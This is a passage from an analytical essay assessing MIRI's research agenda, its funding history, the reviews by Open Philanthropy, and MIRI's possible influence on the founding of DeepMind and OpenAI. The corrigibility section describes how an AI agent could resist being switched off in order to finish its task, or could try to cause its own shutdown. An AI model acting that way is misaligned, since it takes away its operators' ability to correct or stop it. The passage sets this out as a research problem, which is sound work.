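The judgment about relevance did not depend on the sample in the same way. The advisors strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Soares largely accepted that early advanced systems would probably be hard to understand in a principled way. But he thought alignment would be very hard without such understanding, and that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The leading systems of 2026 use deep learning, so on this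 point the advisors' doubts have held up better than Soares's hope.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It still made a grant partly because of MIRI's early influence and partly because it was unsure of its verdict on the research. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and the most optimistic advisor, Christiano, was also the one who had thought about these questions longest.

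### What MIRI predicted and how it replied

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time to talk with its researchers. Soares later told donors he had put the chance that outside reviewers would think one of the papers good on its own at 8%, and at 20% for another. He was right, but MIRI had also said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Such a forecast can explain a bad review without showing that the work was good.

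In a more specific reply, Soares agreed that neither of those two papers was compelling by itself, and said the proof in one had taken less than a week. He said the papers were the two halves of the logical uncertainty problem, and MIRI was interested in them because the obvious solutions conflicted. He thought reviewers had judged how hard it was to prove each result, when the difficult part had been finding the right question. The later paper supports him, since noticing the conflict did lead to logical induction, though an outsider in mid-2016 could not have known that it would.

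Gregory, a commenter on the fundraising thread, was not persuaded. Gregory argued that Open Philanthropy's process had been about as sympathetic as MIRI could hope for, because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. If 100 hours were not enough for Dewey to see the value of the research, Gregory thought the simpler explanation was that it had less value. In Gregory's view, blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

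Soares admitted to communicating badly. Dewey had asked which specific failures would occur in an AI system whose designers did not understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had tried to answer directly. He should have explained at once that MIRI chose its problems as *MIRI's Approach* described, and mostly not by working back from specific failures. This clarifies the disagreement but does not resolve it, because someone who rejects that way of choosing problems has little reason to value the results, however clever the proofs are.

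### The larger grants

Gregory bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. Gregory lost, and the winnings went to MIRI. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017), two and a half times the earlier yearly rate.

The main new evidence was a single review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the funder's explanation, which describes the review as "very positive". The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and both the field and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors considered this person outstanding. A year earlier, the funder had found nobody with similar credentials who was similarly excited about MIRI's research.

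This is the kind of endorsement Maxwell Fritz had asked for in 2015, but it is one person's opinion of one paper, and donors could not check it because Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer in its explanation. The larger grant shows that a careful sceptic came to think better of MIRI's technical ability, but not that the funder had changed its mind about whether the agenda would help. Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2.65 million over two years for alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops and internships.

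### MIRI's own verdicts

By then MIRI had already moved much of its effort elsewhere. In 2017 it began a new research programme that involved more engineering, and in 2018 it stopped publishing results by default, for fear of speeding up the development of superintelligent AI. If MIRI really had found something dangerous, secrecy was the responsible course, but it also prevented outsiders from applying either of Bensinger's measures to the new work. MIRI would have few papers to submit to elite venues, and only MIRI could tell whether a problem had changed class.

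In December 2020 Soares reported that the new programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This was unusually frank for a research institute funded by donations. But because the work was mostly private, nobody outside MIRI could learn much from the failure or judge whether it had given up too early.

When MIRI changed its mission in 2024, it had become "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve alignment in time, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). It continued to support some technical research. MIRI was giving up on finishing the theory in time more than on the mathematics itself, but timing had been part of the argument in 2015, because donors gave early in the hope that the theory would be ready when it was needed.

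In December 2025, a MIRI employee gave a more favourable assessment of the original agenda in the comments on MIRI's fundraising appeal. Speaking personally, the employee rated the Agent Foundations team a clear success "at the time" and wrote that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee said a more ambitious push in 2020 and 2021 had produced "(essentially) nothing", but still thought it had been the right bet. It is unclear from those dates whether this was the programme Soares had written off. The employee was replying to a commenter who had asked how MIRI could tell its successes from its failures, but did not name a particular idea that other researchers had taken up.

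### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is a good candidate for such an idea. An agent that cares only about finishing a task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't finish the task once it is off. Rewarding it for being switched off creates the opposite problem, because it may then try to cause the shutdown. In a 2014 report, MIRI asked how to design an agent that leaves the shutdown decision to its operators and does not try to influence it either way.

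MIRI itself made little further progress on corrigibility for some time. Bourgon rated the year's progress on logical uncertainty and world-models as better than expected, but progress on corrigibility as worse. He thought the problem might be harder than MIRI had assumed, or might have to wait for advances in areas such as logical uncertainty.

Other groups took an interest anyway. Armstrong wrote "Safely Interruptible Agents", one of the two papers at the 2016 uncertainty conference, with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. The paper dealt with learning systems, whereas much of MIRI's other work dealt with theorem provers. That October, Bensinger told donors that Stuart Russell's research group was also interested in corrigibility. He offered this as a sign that MIRI was working on the right problems, and it is better evidence of that than of MIRI's skill at solving them.

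## What would have happened without MIRI

To estimate MIRI's counterfactual impact, one would have to compare two outcomes:

impact = (outcome with MIRI) − (outcome without MIRI)

Nobody can observe what would have happened without MIRI, and there is no other field of AI safety to serve as a control group. Any estimate has to rest on indirect evidence, such as what other people were already doing and how soon they would have got to the rest of MIRI's work.

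MIRI's impact depends heavily on when others would have done the same work. If another group would have written the same paper two years later, MIRI's contribution was to make it available two years sooner. Some of MIRI's donors and researchers would otherwise have helped other groups, and that lost help must be subtracted from its impact. Any harm MIRI did by putting researchers off the subject must also be subtracted, as must any speeding up of dangerous AI, which could make MIRI's total impact negative.

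### Competitors who "don't yet exist"

Bensinger wrote in MIRI's post that he knew of no other research organisation "even claiming to specialize" in early technical work on alignment. He said MIRI would love to have competitors, but "they don't yet exist". He wrote that donors could fund individual researchers, such as Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano, who had both won grants from FLI, but he saw no other group that could run a large or long-term programme.

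This was a fair description of August 2015. GiveWell's overview from the same month names only MIRI, FHI and a couple of newer organisations, and FHI covered a much wider range of subjects. Soares added, in his answer to Tristan Tager on MIRI's blog, that no academic was working on alignment full-time and that the big companies were not doing MIRI's kind of research. He said he knew this from talking to them. Tager had mentioned Google's AI ethics board as a reason to expect more from Google. DeepMind's founders had insisted on a board when they sold their company to Google, but *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) dates its first meeting to 14 August 2015, the day Soares's answer appeared.

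Other organizations soon joined MIRI in the field. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016. OpenAI and DeepMind both built safety teams. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI started Anthropic, planning to develop AI under tighter controls. Soares had counted fewer than five full-time alignment researchers in mid-2014. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, now puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives a broader estimate of a few thousand people working on the most important challenges from AI.

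Bensinger had said that MIRI wanted to expand partly to make competitors appear sooner, so their arrival could count as a success for MIRI. But most of the field's growth came after 2020, when language models were improving fast and gave people reasons to worry independent of MIRI. Companies that sell these models also need them to work as intended. Some version of the field would almost certainly exist today without MIRI, but it is unclear how much later it would have started.

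Even a small difference in timing could outweigh everything MIRI's own researchers did. If MIRI brought the whole field forward by one year, the extra work done by now would equal the field's most recent year of work, which is up to 1,000 researcher-years on the 80,000 Hours figure. The six researchers MIRI had at the end of 2015 would have needed more than 160 years to do as much. If the head start was only a month, the extra work would be about 80 researcher-years. No available evidence can show whether the head start was a month or a year, and MIRI would have to share the credit for it with Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and others.

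MIRI was harder to replace in its own research. Most of the newer groups study language models and other neural networks, and few took up MIRI's technical agenda. Without MIRI, much of the work on logical uncertainty would probably not exist, or would have come much later. But Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted that this work was useful. MIRI's influence on the field probably did more good, but it is much harder to separate from everyone else's.

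### Leaving present-day systems to others

MIRI left safety research on present-day AI to others, partly because Bensinger expected it to happen anyway. Soares had listed what industry's safety researchers were already doing, such as making neural networks easier to inspect, reducing their errors and improving their calibration (how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy). Bensinger was right, and companies have since put far more people on such problems than MIRI could have hired.

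That doesn't mean they do enough of it. Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, discussed the incentives with Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. He said a company has a private reason to keep its customers from thinking its product is unsafe, but much of the harm from AI could fall on society as a whole. He concluded that governments would have to push safety spending up to the level society needs. If he is right, another group working on present-day systems could still have made a difference.

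A problem may also be neglected because solving it would not help much. Suppose a theoretical problem has a 5% chance of mattering and nobody else will work on it, while a practical problem has a 50% chance of mattering but others will do 80% of the work anyway. If a new group would be equally good at both, its work on the practical problem would be worth twice as much (50% × 20% = 10%, compared with 5%). These numbers are invented, and Soares would have put the 5% much higher. But the comparison depends on that number, and Bensinger's argument about crowding is not evidence for it.

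Soares talked with AI researchers in industry about MIRI's open problems and reported three common reactions. Some people said the questions were very important, some said a solution would be wonderful but sounded impossible, and some asked why anyone would need one. All of them said they weren't working on the problems and asked to hear about any answers. This is good evidence that the problems were neglected but much weaker evidence that they were useful, especially since Soares found little pattern in which problems drew which reaction.

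In May 2016, nine months after Bensinger's post, MIRI announced a second research agenda, on the safety of AI systems developed from the machine learning methods of the day. Open Philanthropy thought this research might turn out better than the original agenda, but warned that MIRI might have less of an advantage where its work overlapped with ordinary machine learning.

The value of starting with theory also depended on how much time there was. Soares wrote in August 2015 that he expected smarter-than-human AI this century, but not in the next decade. His view was not unusual. GiveWell cited surveys in which many AI researchers saw a substantial chance that, within 10 to 40 years, machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

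Taken literally, Soares was right, since the decade ended in August 2025 without an AI system that surpassed people at everything. But he may have been only narrowly right. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI has kept improving since then, and forecasters disagree about how much longer it will need to surpass people at everything.

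In Soares's example of chess, it took nearly half a century to get from Shannon's method in principle to a program that beat the world champion. A similar delay after *Logical Induction* appeared in 2016 would put practical tools in the 2060s. Alignment theory need not take that long to apply, and AI that can do mathematics might speed it up. But a plan that starts with problems nobody can solve even in principle needs time to solve them in principle and then in practice, and there may not be enough time left for both.

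Soares noted that critics had asked in 2014 how MIRI could do useful work without knowing what kind of AI people would build, and in 2015 how it could do so when Google was obviously going to use neural networks. He gave both groups much the same answer, comparing MIRI's tools to probability theory and saying they were likely to make advanced AI more transparent, stable and easier to verify "across a variety of different architectures". This is a reasonable defence, since probability theory is older than computers and modern machine learning depends on it. But engineers use probability theory every day, while logical induction has found no comparable use in building or checking language models.

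### Money now or money later

In *Why Now Matters*, Soares wrote that he would rather MIRI have $10 million at once than $20 million in five years. This implies a discount rate of at least about 15% a year, since money has to grow that fast to double in five years. A donor who could earn 7% would turn $10 million into only about $14 million in that time, and so should give immediately if Soares was right.

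By the same figures, a gift would lose fairly little of its value if a donor with serious doubts about the research waited for Open Philanthropy's review. Bensinger had told donors who wanted independent assessments to wait "a year or two". If a gift loses half its value in five years, it loses about 13% in one year and 24% in two.

Bensinger also had to explain why MIRI still needed money when Musk was paying for AI safety research. FLI's first round of grants came to about $7 million, from Musk and Open Philanthropy. MIRI received the fourth-largest project grant. It announced $250,000 over three years for its own research, out of a total of $299,310, with the rest going to AI Impacts, a forecasting project. The research grant was about 3.6% of the round and came to about $83,000 a year, or 5% of MIRI's 2015 expenses of $1.65 million. That winter, MIRI (2015) expected FLI grants to cover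 about $100,000 of its 2016 budget. Bensinger was right that this money did not close MIRI's funding gap.

But a donor in the summer of 2015 was mostly paying for MIRI to hire extra researchers sooner, not for its survival. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Soares's essay asked whether MIRI had enough money to run and to grow, "but not enough money to grow even faster", and called that a need. A reply on MIRI's behalf pointed out that Soares had not used the word "need" but confirmed the rest. The grants, large donations and proceeds from selling the Singularity Summit were enough for a team of five researchers with a year's money in reserve, and the fundraiser would help pay for ten.

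Soares's forecast about funding held up well. In 2016 he told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI could run on $3–4 million a year with two years' reserves. By 2020 MIRI was spending $7.7 million a year, nearly five times as much as in 2015, and its 2025 fundraiser was its first in six years. A small gift mattered more before the larger funding arrived. But the later funders might have paid for much of the same growth anyway, in which case the early donors gave MIRI a few years' head start.

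Soares hoped to use that head start to shape the field. He worried that the new interest in AI safety would go into short-term projects such as safer drones and driverless cars. The leading labs and funders kept long-term risk on their agendas, but most chose methods other than MIRI's. By MIRI's own account, its later research programme had largely failed by 2020. As Soares argued, early money was probably more valuable to MIRI than later money, but that does not show that it made AI much safer.

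### DeepMind and OpenAI

Bensinger did not discuss the possibility that warnings about powerful AI had encouraged people to build it. The best-documented case is DeepMind. In 2010 Hassabis and two colleagues in Britain were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do anything a human brain can. According to Metz and colleagues, all three had a connection to Yudkowsky, and he introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first major investors. Jaan Tallinn, whose views on AI risk owed much to MIRI, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

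Hassabis might have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky. He said he had spent a year preparing for their meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. But he does not seem to have had many other funding options. According to the financial news company Blockworks, Thiel's firm got nearly half of DeepMind in a deal that valued the company at roughly $5 million. Google later bought DeepMind for $650 million. Founders with other good offers probably wouldn't have sold so much for so little, so Yudkowsky's introduction may well have mattered.

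The evidence on OpenAI is less direct. On 3 February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which reproduced the tweet, Altman also said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was there when OpenAI began, so he is a good witness on that last point. But Yudkowsky was by then a harsh critic of companies like OpenAI, and Smoking Robot read the tweet as a retort, so Altman may have exaggerated to annoy him.

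Metz and colleagues give a different account of how OpenAI started. Around 2012, Hassabis warned Musk that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Musk had not thought of this, and soon invested in DeepMind. He lost his influence over the company when Google bought it, and in July 2015 he quarrelled with Google's Larry Page over whether AI would destroy humanity. A few weeks later he had dinner with Altman and several researchers, which led to the founding of OpenAI. MIRI could have influenced Musk through Hassabis or Bostrom's book, but his anger at Page and his loss of influence over DeepMind also played a large part in OpenAI's founding.

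Mallaby described to Mounk a wider pattern in which each group's fear of what others might do became a reason to start another competitor. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg met at a lecture on safety, Musk and Altman first talked about making OpenAI safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough. The blogger henryaj goes further in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, arguing that effective altruists discovered early how predictably language models improve with size, and so made it less risky for companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. He concedes that all this might have happened anyway.

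According to Big Think, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Ezra Klein that he realised on the day OpenAI launched that "humanity probably wasn't going to survive this". In 2015 Soares described good relations with AI scientists in industry and hoped MIRI's tools would help every company build safer systems, but in their 2025 book he and Yudkowsky called for governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. Both regard the race between the labs as a disaster, so by their own values any part MIRI had in starting it would be a serious harm.

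There is a good case that the AI race would have come without MIRI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed how well a neural network could recognise objects. Baidu offered them $12 million to join it, and they responded by holding an auction. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid, and Hinton's team ended the bidding at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google. Facebook tried to buy DeepMind. The large companies saw that AI was valuable without needing Yudkowsky to tell them. They might not have aimed openly at AGI so early, but they had the money, the computers and a growing number of the best researchers.

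Without DeepMind and OpenAI, the leading labs might also have cared less about safety. DeepMind's founders made Google agree not to use their technology for military purposes. Facebook had offered them more money but refused their conditions. That may count in favour of the people who warned the founders, though Musk's experience with the ethics board suggests such promises gave outsiders little control.

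Supporters and critics of MIRI should judge its effects on AI safety research and on AI companies by the same standard. Someone who credits its warnings with the growth of safety research can't easily deny that those warnings also helped inspire companies whose founders had heard the same arguments. And if deep learning would have produced those companies anyway, it would probably have produced much of the safety field too. This reasoning applies less to the introduction to Thiel, because in 2010, two years before Hinton's auction, very few investors would fund an attempt to build AGI.
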